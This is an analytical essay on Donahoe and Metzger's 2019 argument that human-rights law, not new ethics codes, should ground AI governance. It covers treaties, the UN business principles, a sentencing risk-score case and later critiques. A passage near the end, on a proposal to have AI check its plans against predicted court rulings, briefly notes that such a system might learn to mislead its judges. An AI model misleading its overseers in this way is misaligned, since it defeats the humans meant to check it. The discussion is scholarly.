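# Donahoe and Metzger's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" (2019)

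## Ethics codes and human-rights law before April 2019

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2019), a twelve-page article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Eileen Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger argue that artificial intelligence (AI) calls for new ways of governing but no new moral principles, because international human-rights law already supplies the principles needed. When they wrote, companies, professional bodies and research groups were publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI. A smaller group of lawyers and campaigners had begun to reply that there was already a body of law on the same questions.

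Donahoe and Metzger both worked at Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator, Donahoe as executive director and Metzger as associate director for research. Donahoe had earlier been US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, which in 2012 adopted by consensus the first UN resolution on human rights on the internet. Her diplomatic experience probably explains some of the article's emphasis on agreement between states.

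### The human-rights framework

The human-rights framework consists of the UN's human-rights declarations, treaties and guidelines, and the bodies that interpret them. It begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. The rights in the Declaration include equal treatment, a fair trial, privacy, free expression, work and an adequate standard of living.

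The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not a treaty, and whether it is binding is disputed. The Australian Human Rights Commission reports one view, that the Declaration has become customary international law (rules that bind states because states have long treated them as binding), since governments have constantly invoked it for more than fifty years. According to *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), a report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Canada and many other states instead hold that a state must observe the Declaration because it has joined the UN Charter, which is a binding treaty.

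Firmer obligations come from two treaties that the UN opened for signature in 1966 and that took effect in 1976. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains mostly negative rights (rights against interference), such as free expression and privacy. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights contains mostly positive rights (rights to receive something), such as education. States that ratify the first must honour it at once, while those that ratify the second promise to realise its rights step by step, as their resources allow. Neither treaty binds a state that has not ratified it. In 2019 the United States had not ratified the economic and social covenant, and China had not ratified the civil and political one, so each of the two leading countries in AI was bound by only one of the covenants. Lawyers call the Declaration and the two covenants together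 the International Bill of Human Rights.

States must respect these rights themselves and stop others within their jurisdiction, including companies, from violating them. As Raso and colleagues point out, the duty continues when a state hands a public service to a private contractor. A government that buys software to score benefit applicants therefore cannot pass the responsibility to the vendor.

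The law allows some limits on most rights if they pass a test, usually known as the proportionality test. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur (an independent expert) on freedom of opinion and expression, set it out in a 2018 UN report on AI. Governments may never restrict the freedom to hold an opinion, but they may restrict the freedom to express one if they meet three conditions. A clear and public law must provide for the restriction, with independent judges to interpret it. The restriction must serve an aim that the treaty names, such as national security, public health or the rights of other people. It must also be the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim, and it must leave the essence of the right intact. Andersen applied the same reasoning to AI surveillance in *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2018 report for the campaign group Access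 Now. She argued that watching a whole population around the clock goes further than public safety or crime prevention requires and would almost certainly violate the right to privacy.

People whose rights a state has violated also have a right to a remedy, a procedure that can stop, correct or compensate for the violation. The procedure must include a prompt and impartial investigation, and people have to know that it exists. Kaye notes in his United Nations report that automated decisions pose a specific difficulty, because people who do not know that an algorithm was used in a decision about them have no reason to complain. Even if they know, an expert may be unable to explain how the system reached its result.

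UN committees publish "general comments", which are authoritative interpretations of human-rights treaties. National and international courts apply the treaties to particular cases and can order governments to act. Special rapporteurs such as Kaye investigate a subject and report on it, but they can only make recommendations.

All of this law speaks first to states, while companies build most AI. The UN's answer for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding principles on business and human rights*, a set of 31 principles, each with a short commentary. John Ruggie, the UN secretary-general's special representative on the subject, prepared them over six years, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011. They have three parts:

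- States must protect people against human-rights abuses by businesses.
- Companies should respect human rights, which means that they avoid causing or contributing to harm and try to prevent harm to which a business relationship links them directly.
- Victims should have access to a remedy, through the courts or by other means.

Under the second part, a company should practise "due diligence", a continuing effort to find, prevent and reduce the risks its business creates for people's rights. One tool for this is the human-rights impact assessment, a study of how a product or policy may affect those rights. Kaye applied the principles to companies that use AI. Management would publicly commit to respecting users' rights in every AI application. Staff would examine the systems for actual and possible harm, act on what they found, and keep reviewing the systems in consultation with the public.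 Anyone harmed by a system would have access to a remedy.

*The corporate responsibility to respect human rights*, a guide to the Guiding Principles, acknowledges that they do not have the force of law. A company that ignores them breaks no law unless a legislature has written the same requirement into a statute. This part of the framework is therefore nearly as voluntary for an AI company as a code of ethics, but it is backed by the separate, binding duty of states to control what companies do.

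### The ethics codes

In this debate, an ethics code is a voluntary statement of principles for AI issued by a company, profession or other group. In a survey published later in 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues counted 84 sets of principles or guidelines.

Some of the best-known ethics codes came from outside the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published the Asilomar AI Principles after a conference in California in January 2017. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical professional body, started a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems and published a treatise, *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its central idea was that people would get the full benefit of the technology only if engineers aligned it with society's values and ethical principles. The Partnership on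 AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, set out to formulate best practices, improve public understanding of AI and give companies and civil society a place to talk.

The two camps overlapped from the start. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 belonged to the Partnership on AI and co-chaired several of the IEEE's working groups. It was also among the sharpest critics of such efforts, as shown in its *Governance with teeth* (2019), published the same month as Donahoe and Metzger's article.

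Google published its AI principles after employees protested against its work with the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which ARTICLE 19 describes as a partnership to improve drone targeting with AI. At the start of June 2018, the *New York Times* reported that Google would not renew the contract. In the principles that followed, Google undertook to build systems that benefit society and to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. It also promised not to pursue certain kinds of technology, a promise it revised years later. The order of events matters for judging the principles, because pressure from employees ended the contract before Google had published any principles to apply.

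Microsoft employees also objected to plans to sell AI to governments, and in July 2018 the company urged Congress to regulate facial recognition. Microsoft had its own AI principles and an internal committee, AETHER, that advised on which AI technologies the company should deploy. Microsoft said it had cut off some sales on the committee's advice, but it did not disclose which sales or how the committee had reached its view.

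ARTICLE 19 complained that nobody outside a company could hold it to such commitments. Google had not disclosed how far its principles shaped its work. It had also appointed an ethics board that included members who, in ARTICLE 19's judgement, stood for the opposite of those principles, and dissolved it within days after protests inside and outside the company. ARTICLE 19 also cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software engineers to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and observed no effect on their work. This single experiment tested a general professional code, so it is weak evidence about AI principles that a company's managers might enforce. The lack of disclosure is a stronger point, though the principles may have changed Google's work out of public view.

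Governments had mostly adopted the language of ethics as well. By April 2019, at least 25 countries had published national AI strategies. Raso and colleagues found that the French and Indian papers, each more than a hundred pages long, barely mentioned human rights. Kaye noted with concern that a committee of the British House of Lords had produced 200 pages on AI without using the term.

### The case for human rights in 2018 and early 2019

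The reply took shape in about ten months. In April 2018 Mark Latonero of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, brought together technology companies, campaigners, academics and officials for a two-day workshop. According to van Veen and Cath's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they discussed why human rights were relevant to the debate on AI at all.

One group of answers relied on the force of law. In May 2018 Amnesty International and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, on how to prevent discrimination by machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from data. They described human-rights law as a binding foundation for ethical frameworks and said it already included accountability and remedies. They also said a company should not deploy a system in a setting where it finds the risk of discrimination too high or impossible to reduce, a provision that few company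 codes contained.

Kaye took the same position in August. He valued ethics as a way to work through particular problems, but not as a replacement for human rights, which every state has a legal duty to uphold. He also suspected that enthusiasm for ethics often concealed resistance to regulation. Andersen was more conciliatory in November and gave an example of how ethics and human rights could work together. When a company adopts a principle against reinforcing social bias, the right to non-discrimination gives that principle a more exact meaning, and human-rights institutions offer a remedy if the company breaks it.

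Other writers put less stress on legal force and more on having a common standard. In September 2018, Raso and colleagues gave the most detailed account of what such a standard could reveal. They measured the effect of AI by first establishing how well a field such as criminal justice respected people's rights before the software arrived, and then asking what the software changed. Without the first step, people may blame AI for injustices or credit it with achievements that predate it.

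The Harvard group applied the method to criminal justice, credit, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay marking. It found that AI affected privacy more than any other right, and that the effects on equality, free expression, association, assembly and work had so far been more harmful than helpful. The same system could also have opposite effects on one right for different people. Risk scores in the courts, for example, might lead to fewer needless jailings among the majority but more mistaken ones among marginalised groups. The group inferred these effects from published material because companies kept the details of most systems secret. It left out autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the law of armed conflict was a better guide to them than human-rights law. Three of its members, Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso (2018), followed the report with a post, *It's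 not enough AI be ethical it must also be rights respecting*, asking for human rights to have "pride of place" among the guides to AI.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (October 2018), Latonero called human rights a "North Star" for AI and recommended impact assessments throughout the life of a system. He acknowledged that human-rights principles were not written as technical specifications, so lawyers and engineers would have to translate them together.

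Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, campaigners and academics, set out the advantages most compactly in a February 2019 post in the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series. He wrote that the human-rights framework offers agreed norms, a shared language, working institutions and a moral compass. He also acknowledged that the law mainly governs states, that it assumes territorial borders, which data cross easily, and that states disagree about what particular rights mean. On the last problem, he argued that starting from a less established set of norms would surely produce even more disagreement. That is a good reason to prefer human rights to starting from scratch, but it does less to show that states will agree on how to apply them to AI.

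Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, agreed in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI already touched almost every right in the Universal Declaration, and he expected that changes in work would later call many people's place in society into question. He also considered machines that might surpass humans intellectually and perhaps morally. In the 2018 working paper behind the article, he explained that such machines would cast doubt on a tacit assumption behind human rights, that humans rank above other forms of life. He called the prospect highly speculative. Among these writers, only Risse asked whether AI might one day unsettle the foundations of human rights as well as threaten particular rights.

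Donahoe and Metzger knew much of this work. They cite Kaye, Latonero and Access Now as already applying human rights to AI, and list the Berkman Klein report in their first endnote. They also name Dunja Mijatović, the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, and a University of Essex project that had asked the British Parliament to adopt the human-rights framework for regulating AI. Others therefore held this position before April 2019, when Donahoe and Metzger presented it in a journal about democracy and concluded from it that the framework could serve as the moral foundation for governing AI as a whole.

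## The article's argument, step by step

Donahoe and Metzger describe AI as machines that go beyond their explicit programming and make choices in ways that resemble human reasoning. Put more simply, they write, AI automates decisions that people used to make. This description suits their argument because a parole decision affects a prisoner's rights whether an official or a machine makes it, and human-rights law already applies when an official does.

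### Four layers of concern

The most dramatic public fear about AI is that machines will take control of society or that weapons will turn on their makers. Donahoe and Metzger connect this fear with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed human reasoning. They note that experts disagree about whether anyone can build AGI, and they set it aside as something that "may never exist". Later forecasts have made that judgement riskier to rely on.

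Another debate is about which uses of AI are ethical and who should decide. The article's main example is facial recognition. Many people unlock their phones with it, it has helped diagnose a rare genetic disease, and in Delhi it helped trace 3,000 missing children in four days. It also allows a state to watch law-abiding citizens continuously, which Donahoe and Metzger say was already happening in China. The employee protests at Google and Microsoft are part of this debate because they were objections to particular sales to governments.

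AI can also cause unintended harm. Biased training data can produce biased results that look objective. Companies train AI on personal data whether or not people have fully consented, and the spread of digital systems creates new security weaknesses. Automation may put people out of work and increase inequality.

Donahoe and Metzger describe the remaining layer, human agency and democratic accountability, as more fundamental. A platform that selects information to suit a user's preferences may weaken the user's freedom to choose by determining what they see. In government, several US jurisdictions had begun to use AI in decisions about sentencing, parole, social services and employment. If the responsible officials do not understand how a system reached its result, they cannot properly answer for that result. Donahoe and Metzger conclude that governments relying on AI must examine how it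 affects people's rights and provide timely remedies when it is wrong. Human-rights law is most useful on this layer because it mainly concerns how governments may treat people.

### The objection to ethics codes

Donahoe and Metzger call the ethics codes valuable and accept that companies may write their own, but deny that such codes can together form a general framework. Each code covers only some of the risks, and none has broad support across countries or across governments, companies and campaigners. A code also has no authority over anyone who did not help to draft it. If Google declines to build a surveillance system because of its principles, a competitor that never adopted them can build it. Donahoe and Metzger expect the same problem between countries, which will compete to innovate and may ignore the harm to others if there is no global standard.

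The complaint about authority also applies in part to human-rights treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. But every UN member has ratified at least one of the main ones, while a code usually covers one company or group. A company can also rewrite its principles on its own, which a state cannot do with a treaty.

### The person at the centre, and the breadth of the rights

Donahoe and Metzger claim four advantages for the human-rights framework: it starts from the person, covers a wide range of problems, places duties on both states and companies, and has global legitimacy.

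Starting from the person means judging an AI system by what it does to people and their rights. Many ethics codes also promise to benefit people, but human rights differ because they belong to each individual. A system that helps most people and wrongs a few may satisfy a promise to benefit society, but the few can still object that it violated their rights.

To show the breadth of the framework, Donahoe and Metzger match articles of the Universal Declaration with problems that AI raises:

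| Articles | Rights | Problems with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair machine decisions, especially in government |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons beyond human control, and an arms race to build them |
| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Decisions that are opaque or unfair, or for which nobody answers |
| 12 | Privacy | Loss of privacy and misuse of personal data |
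| 19 | Freedom of opinion and expression, including access to information | Algorithms that moderate content and select what users see |
| 20 and 21 | Association, peaceful assembly and political participation | Effects on human agency, civic groups and democratic processes |
| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Workers who lose their jobs to AI |

The list covers nearly every worry in the four layers, and no company code of the time had a comparable range. It includes economic questions, which codes about bias and transparency tended to leave out. The main omission is AGI, which appears only indirectly, through weapons that escape human control. The first row also contains a small error. Article 7 guarantees equal protection but is not listed, while Article 2 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Declaration's rights.

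Matching a right with a problem shows that the right is relevant, but it does not always show what to do. Article 23 gives a warehouse worker replaced by a robot a claim to the government's attention. It does not specify whether the government should pay for retraining, tax the robot or slow its introduction. Donahoe and Metzger accordingly write that these rights "can guide" decisions about displaced workers.

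### What states and companies must do

Donahoe and Metzger argue that no other proposed framework for AI defines individual rights, government obligations and company responsibilities as fully as the human rights framework does. They base government obligations on the duties to protect people and to provide a remedy, and company responsibilities on the UN Guiding Principles. They think the Principles suit AI especially well because private companies' products affect so many areas of life, often in ways that outsiders cannot see.

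However, Donahoe and Metzger summarize the companies' part inaccurately. They write that firms have responsibilities to "respect and protect" human rights when their own products, services and operations are involved. In the United Nations text, states must protect human rights (Principle 1) and companies should respect them (Principle 11). "Respect and protect" also appears in a shorter version of the article, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *Reconciling artificial intelligence and human rights*, so it was probably not an editing mistake.

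Protecting rights means stopping other people from violating them, which states do through legislation, police and courts. The United Nations asks less of companies. If a customer uses a company's product to cause harm, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and should consider ending the relationship if that fails. A reader who took the article literally might expect an AI company to go further and police its customers.

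Donahoe and Metzger also suggest that firms have to remedy violations wherever their own products are involved. Principle 22 is narrower, since a company should help to provide a remedy if it caused or contributed to the harm, but need not if its product was merely linked to it. They also say that companies are expected to publish reports on their due diligence. Under the Principles, formal reports are expected only where there is a risk of severe harm, with allowance for commercial confidentiality. Donahoe and Metzger therefore make the framework look more demanding of companies than it is, although they keep its larger division of labour by stating that the legal obligation to protect remains with states.

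### Global legitimacy

The last advantage is political. States negotiated the human-rights framework together, wrote it into national constitutions and regulations, and risk censure from other states when they violate it. Donahoe and Metzger do not claim that any state complies fully, and they grant that states interpret the rights in "vastly different ways". But they point out that even governments with no real commitment to human rights often describe their conduct in the framework's language.

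Donahoe and Metzger also make a tactical argument against negotiating a new framework for AI. They think one negotiated now would probably contain weaker commitments to human dignity than the existing human rights framework. Authoritarian governments might welcome the chance to move away from human rights norms in digital matters, and Donahoe and Metzger argue that democracies should resist this. If most states instead unite behind the commitments they have already made, reluctant states may follow.

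This argument is in tension with the appeal to consensus. If states would refuse to accept the same commitments today, the framework's legitimacy rests more on past promises than on present agreement. The two points don't contradict each other, because treaties are meant to bind states even after their governments lose enthusiasm. The argument also gives a reason against replacing human rights with something new, but not against a further treaty on AI that builds on them.

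Donahoe and Metzger cite a UN resolution on the internet to show that the old rights still apply to new technology. The UN Human Rights Council's *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2012) affirms that people's offline rights "must also be protected online", in particular freedom of expression. The Council adopted it without a vote on 5 July 2012. Donahoe, then US ambassador, helped present it to the press and said that human rights online were as real as those offline, according to IP-Watch's *New UN Human Rights Council Resolution on Internet Rights* (2012).

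The Council adopted the 2012 resolution without a vote, which can suggest more agreement than there was. According to AFP's *Human Rights Council backs Internet freedom* (2012), the resolution had 85 co-sponsors, 30 of them among the Council's 47 members, but countries including China, Russia and India opposed it. The Council repeated the principle in 2014 and 2016, as ARTICLE 19's *UNHRC* records, so it was more than a temporary compromise. The 2012 text is two pages long and does not mention automated decisions. It supports the view that rights still apply when technology changes, but leaves open how they apply to a particular machine.

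Ratification is a harder test of the consensus. More than 160 states have joined each of the two 1966 covenants, far beyond the reach of any ethics code. The United States and China are exceptions. The United States signed both covenants on 5 October 1977 but ratified only the civil and political one, on 8 June 1992, according to the University of Minnesota's *Ratification of International Human Rights Treaties*. In August 2025 a UN committee was still encouraging it to ratify the economic and social covenant, among other treaties, according to *Compilation of information* (2025), a summary of UN findings by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). This reluctance is striking because the United States was central to getting economic and social rights into the Universal Declaration, as CSIS notes in *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?*

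China's record is the reverse. It ratified the economic and social covenant on 27 March 2001, according to *International Human Rights Materials*, a list from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. It signed the civil and political covenant on 5 October 1998 but did not ratify it. OHCHR's *Compilation of information* for China's January 2024 human-rights review shows a UN expert still urging it to do so. A signature commits a state only to avoid defeating a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

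The gaps involve rights that are important to the article. The United States has not accepted the treaty on work and living standards, which Donahoe and Metzger apply to people displaced by AI. China has not accepted the treaty on privacy, expression and political participation, which they apply to surveillance and online platforms. The two governments also disagree on principle. China's leaders have long held that human-rights standards should vary by country and that economic development is a key human right, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. The two governments share a vocabulary and the Universal Declaration, but not a full set of treaty obligations. This is enough to support the authors' modest claim that human rights have more international standing than any ethics code, but not to show that the leading AI powers agree on what human rights require of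 AI.

### The practical proposals

Donahoe and Metzger want to shift attention from choosing principles to applying them. They begin with transparency about the algorithms that governments and companies use to make decisions. They endorse Kaye's request that platforms explain how AI selects what users see and let users opt out. Twitter had recently made it easier for users to see posts in reverse chronological order.

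Donahoe and Metzger also support human rights by design, the practice of considering a technology's effects on rights while engineers are still building it. Developers would ask what the technology will mean for the rights of "the people who use it", and human-rights impact assessments would help them answer. Donahoe and Metzger recommend Microsoft's assessments as a model. The phrase "the people who use it" is too narrow for many government systems, where the user is an official and the person at risk is someone else.

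Donahoe and Metzger argue that governments should watch more closely what companies do with AI and consider human rights before buying AI or using it in public services. They call for "clear consequences" when governments or companies fail to comply, and for remedies for violations. They also want policymakers to learn about the technology, technologists to learn about human rights, and all students to learn about both.

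The proposals are sensible, but most of them don't specify who would be responsible for carrying them out. Donahoe and Metzger do not say which body would check an impact assessment, which findings should stop a purchase, or what penalty a company would face. They most need this detail in their call for clear consequences, since they fault ethics codes for lacking authority over outsiders.

### An example: a risk score in sentencing

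Donahoe and Metzger mention sentencing only briefly, citing a 2016 ProPublica investigation that reported that software for predicting future crimes was biased against Black people. A hypothetical case shows how their framework would work. A court buys a program from a private vendor. The program compares a convicted person's details, such as age and criminal record, with those of past offenders, and gives the judge a score for the person's risk of reoffending. The judge imposes a longer sentence partly because the score is high.

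Several of the rights Donahoe and Metzger list apply here. The right to non-discrimination is at stake if the score treats groups unequally. Articles 8 to 11 of the Universal Declaration include the rights to an effective remedy, freedom from arbitrary detention and a fair hearing. A hearing is hardly fair if the defendant cannot find out what the score was based on or correct a mistake in it. The right to privacy limits the personal information the program may use. Article 3, which Donahoe and Metzger apply to weapons, also protects liberty. The 1966 civil and political covenant turns most of these rights into treaty obligations and adds a convicted person's right to have a higher court review the sentence.

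The state owes the defendant all of this, even though it bought the program from someone else. The United Nations advises states to write their human-rights expectations into such contracts and to provide independent monitoring. Here, the court system would test the program before buying it and keep checking its results. It would tell defendants that the judge had seen a score, let them challenge it, and resentence anyone imprisoned too long because of a faulty score.

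The vendor's responsibilities begin before the sale, because due diligence should start as early as possible and can shape the contract itself. Under Principles 17 to 21 the vendor should:

- look for ways in which the score could harm people's rights, with special attention to vulnerable groups
- consult people whom the score may affect, or credible experts if that is impossible
- act on what it finds, and track whether the changes work
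- be ready to explain publicly what it has done.

The vendor's responsibility after a harmful sentence depends on its part in the harm. If the program confused two people's criminal records, the vendor contributed to the wrong sentence and should help put it right, for example by correcting the score and giving the appeal court the evidence it needs. The vendor has a weaker responsibility if it designed the score for assigning people to drug treatment and the judge, against its instructions, used the score to set prison terms. The vendor should then press the court to stop, and consider withdrawing the program if the court refuses.

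Secrecy is likely to cause conflict, because the vendor may want to keep its formula confidential while the defendant needs to know how the program produced the score. The state can avoid much of this conflict by refusing to buy a program that defendants cannot examine. The framework is useful here because it identifies who owes what to whom and shows that acting before the purchase is most effective.

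### Which equality counts

The right to non-discrimination is harder to apply. Suppose the court tests the program on two groups of 100 people each and obtains these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
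| Share of reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The vendor can correctly say that the program treats the groups equally, because a flag is right 60% of the time in both. A defendant from group A can reply, also correctly, that a person in that group who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be falsely flagged as a similar person in group B.

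The difference arises because the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and *p* the share of flags that are right. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *b*/(1 − *b*). In this example *t* and *p* are 0.6 in both groups, so the first two factors multiply to 0.4. The last factor is 1 in group A, where half the people reoffend, and 0.25 in group B, where a fifth do. The program therefore wrongly flags 40% of non-reoffenders in group A and 10% in group B. As long as it makes some false flags and the groups reoffend at different rates, *t*, *p* and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged cannot all be equal across the groups.

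Any correction therefore has a drawback. To reduce the false flags in group A to 10%, the program could wrongly flag only five of the 50 people who do not reoffend. If its flags were still right 60% of the time, it would correctly flag seven or eight reoffenders in that group instead of 30. The court could instead accept flags that are right more often in group A than in group B, but then a flag would indicate a higher risk of reoffending for a defendant in group A than for one in group B.

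The figures also depend on the court knowing who reoffended. Courts know only who was arrested or convicted again, and if police watch group A more closely, part of the difference between the groups is due to policing. In its 2025 compilation on the United States, OHCHR reports the view of UN experts that systemic racism is evident in the harsher sentencing of Black people. Better data might reduce the gap between the groups, but the choice between kinds of equality would remain wherever the groups really differed.

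Article 2 does not settle that choice. The proportionality test helps a little, because a court can ask whether it needs the score at all and whether a less harmful method would serve the same purpose. The court may decide to do without the program, but if it keeps it, someone has to decide which error matters more and how far public safety can justify that error.

Donahoe and Metzger conclude that AI's challenges "do not require new normative principles". The sentencing case supports them if a principle is a broad commitment such as equality, because existing rights are enough to identify what is at stake. But if principles must also settle which form of equality takes priority, the Universal Declaration is incomplete until a legislature, court or UN committee interprets it, and interpreting it will involve a new moral judgement.

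## How scholars used and criticised the argument, 2019 to 2023

Scholars cited Donahoe and Metzger's article for quite different purposes. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) lists it in a footnote with five other works that call for a human-rights approach to AI. Other writers built on particular claims in it. Most critics in these years addressed the wider case for human rights rather than this article, so their objections apply to it only where it makes the same claims.

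### Repairing the ethics codes

Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, quoted the article's criticism that ethics codes guide those who commit to them but do not establish a broad framework for governing AI. She drew a different lesson from this criticism. Many codes addressed governments, but she saw few resulting changes in government policy, so she set out to make the codes more usable as a complement to human rights. She did not judge which approach was better.

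Her model was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in April 2019. The group invited public comments on a draft. After publication, it invited more comments and tested its checklist in 50 day-long interviews with companies. The Commission then based its proposed legal duties for high-risk AI on the guidelines' seven requirements.

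Stix derived three steps from this history. Before writing a code, its drafters should survey the technology, the existing law and the public's understanding of both. They should then involve people from many fields and let outsiders comment. After publishing the code, they should provide ways to apply it, such as tests and technical standards.

The survey is meant to make vague principles more specific. If a code requires that AI not unduly influence people, a survey might show that no tool reliably detects synthetic video and audio, and that California's law requiring bots to identify themselves does not cover everything an AI system produces. The drafters would then know which gap to ask the government to close. Stix contrasts this with a New York City task force on automated decisions. Critics attributed its weak recommendations partly to a lack of resources for such a survey.

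The European example partly rebuts Donahoe and Metzger, because a code can bind people who never signed it once a legislature adopts its contents. However, Stix picked the guidelines because they had influenced policy, so they are weak evidence of how often codes succeed. The expert group had also based the guidelines on fundamental rights. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a similar overlap in an IEEE standard for ethical design, whose first principle is the protection of human rights. For documents like these, the article overstates the contrast between ethics codes and human rights.

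### Human rights as limits on a machine

Bajgar, an AI researcher at Oxford, and Horenovsky, a legal scholar in Prague, made the most ambitious use of the article in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2023. They build on Donahoe and Metzger's claims that human rights cover a wide range of concerns and rest on a broad consensus. They ask how a machine could respect such rights in situations its makers never foresaw.

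They keep only negative rights, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. They see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions, and they think states disagree less about negative rights than about economic and social ones. This loses some of the breadth that Donahoe and Metzger valued. For example, it leaves out the right to an adequate standard of living, which would protect workers who lose their jobs to AI.

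Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to agree, because no government wants dangerous machines violating rights in its streets. This is plausible for a malfunctioning robot, but much less so for cameras that a government has bought to watch its own citizens. The proposal also sets aside military and security uses, so part of its consensus comes from leaving out the uses on which states disagree most.

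The rights are too abstract to program directly, so the proposal defines them through a judge. A behaviour complies with human rights if a particular adjudication system, such as a court or an international commission, would judge that it does. States would first agree on a convention that lists the protected rights, and the adjudicators would apply it to real and hypothetical cases. An AI system would learn to predict their decisions and would check each plan before acting:

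1. The system passes its plan, and what it knows about the situation, to a trained model.
2. The model estimates how likely the plan is to violate a right and how serious the violation would be, and combines the two into an expected penalty.
3. If the expected penalty is above a fixed limit, the system drops the plan.
4. If it is below the limit, the system subtracts it from the reward it expects for doing its task, so that it still prefers safer plans.
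5. If the system is unsure, it chooses something it is confident is allowed, or asks a person.

A cleaning robot, for instance, could keep a house spotless by locking the owners out. The penalty should rule out that plan even if nobody thought to write a rule against it.

The model would learn partly from court decisions, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Past cases mostly concern people, companies and governments, so the model would also need to learn from statutes, human feedback on its behaviour and examples from private firms that specialise in safety. Only a few disputes would reach the official adjudicators.

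The penalty must be large enough to outweigh any reward. Let *R* be the highest reward the system can earn, *P* the penalty for a violation and *q* the highest probability of a violation people will tolerate. A plan that earns *R* and has a probability *v* of violating a right is worth *R* − *vP*, while doing nothing is worth zero. To make every plan with a risk above *q* worse than doing nothing, *P* must be at least *R*/*q*. If *R* is 100 and the tolerated risk is one in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 1% risk is then worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, and the system rejects it. A plan with a risk of one in 10,000 is worth 100 − 10 = 90 and can go ahead.

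Bajgar and Horenovsky give the penalty as *R*/*p*, where *p* is the probability with which the system should respect the right. This must be a mistake, and the divisor should be 1 − *p*. With *R* at 100 and *p* at 0.999, their formula gives a penalty of only about 100, so a plan with a 50% chance of violating the right would still be worth about 50. The method also needs a maximum reward, which some goals lack. They give the example of a system told to maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants.

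A harder problem is that training a system to satisfy judges can reward it for misleading them. Bajgar and Horenovsky, who call this one of the main open challenges, suggest deciding at random whether the system carries out a plan. If the plan goes ahead, people can check how accurately the system predicted the consequences. If it does not, a later, better-equipped panel that the plan has not influenced can judge it from the prediction.

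They asked GPT-3, an early language model, about a recommender system that feeds users conspiracy theories to make their clicks more predictable, and it identified a violation of freedom of thought. They did not consider such answers reliable. The far better models released since then should recognise violations more often, but they may also be better at misleading a panel.

Few computer scientists were working on human rights. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of a conference on fairness in machine learning. Only one research paper and two tutorials engaged with human-rights scholarship. The survey covers too early a period to measure the article's influence, but it shows how little contact the two fields had when Donahoe and Metzger asked them to work together.

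### When rights conflict

In July 2019 the philosopher Cansu Canca argued in a United Nations University post that the Universal Declaration can help identify a moral problem but cannot solve it. She named the Berkman Klein report as her target and did not mention Donahoe and Metzger.

Canca's example is AI that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves the right to life, but developers need patients' data to build the system, which threatens the right to privacy. If engineers can protect privacy without making the system worse, every moral theory supports doing so, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights isn't needed. If they cannot, they must turn to ethics for an answer, Canca writes, because the Declaration doesn't give one. A utilitarian would look for the option that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask what privacy and consent require once names are removed from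 the data, and a theorist of justice would ask which groups gain and lose.

Human-rights law gives more guidance on conflicts between rights than this suggests. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration lets the law limit rights to secure other people's rights, and courts use the proportionality test to decide how far such limits may go. Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that most human rights are principles, which courts try to fulfil as far as possible and weigh against each other when they conflict. A few, such as the ban on torture, are absolute.

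Suppose a hospital wants to train a program on patients' records to detect a cancer. The program would find 95 of every 100 cases if it were trained on full records, 94 if names and other identifying details were removed, and 80 if it were trained only on records from patients who consent.

Protecting health is a legitimate aim, so if the law allows the hospital to use the records, the court's decision would depend on whether something less intrusive would achieve that aim. Records without names work almost as well as full records, so the hospital would struggle to justify using the full ones. Asking for consent protects privacy best, but the program would miss another 14 cases in every 100. The court would have to weigh those missed cancers against the chance that someone could still trace records without names to particular patients.

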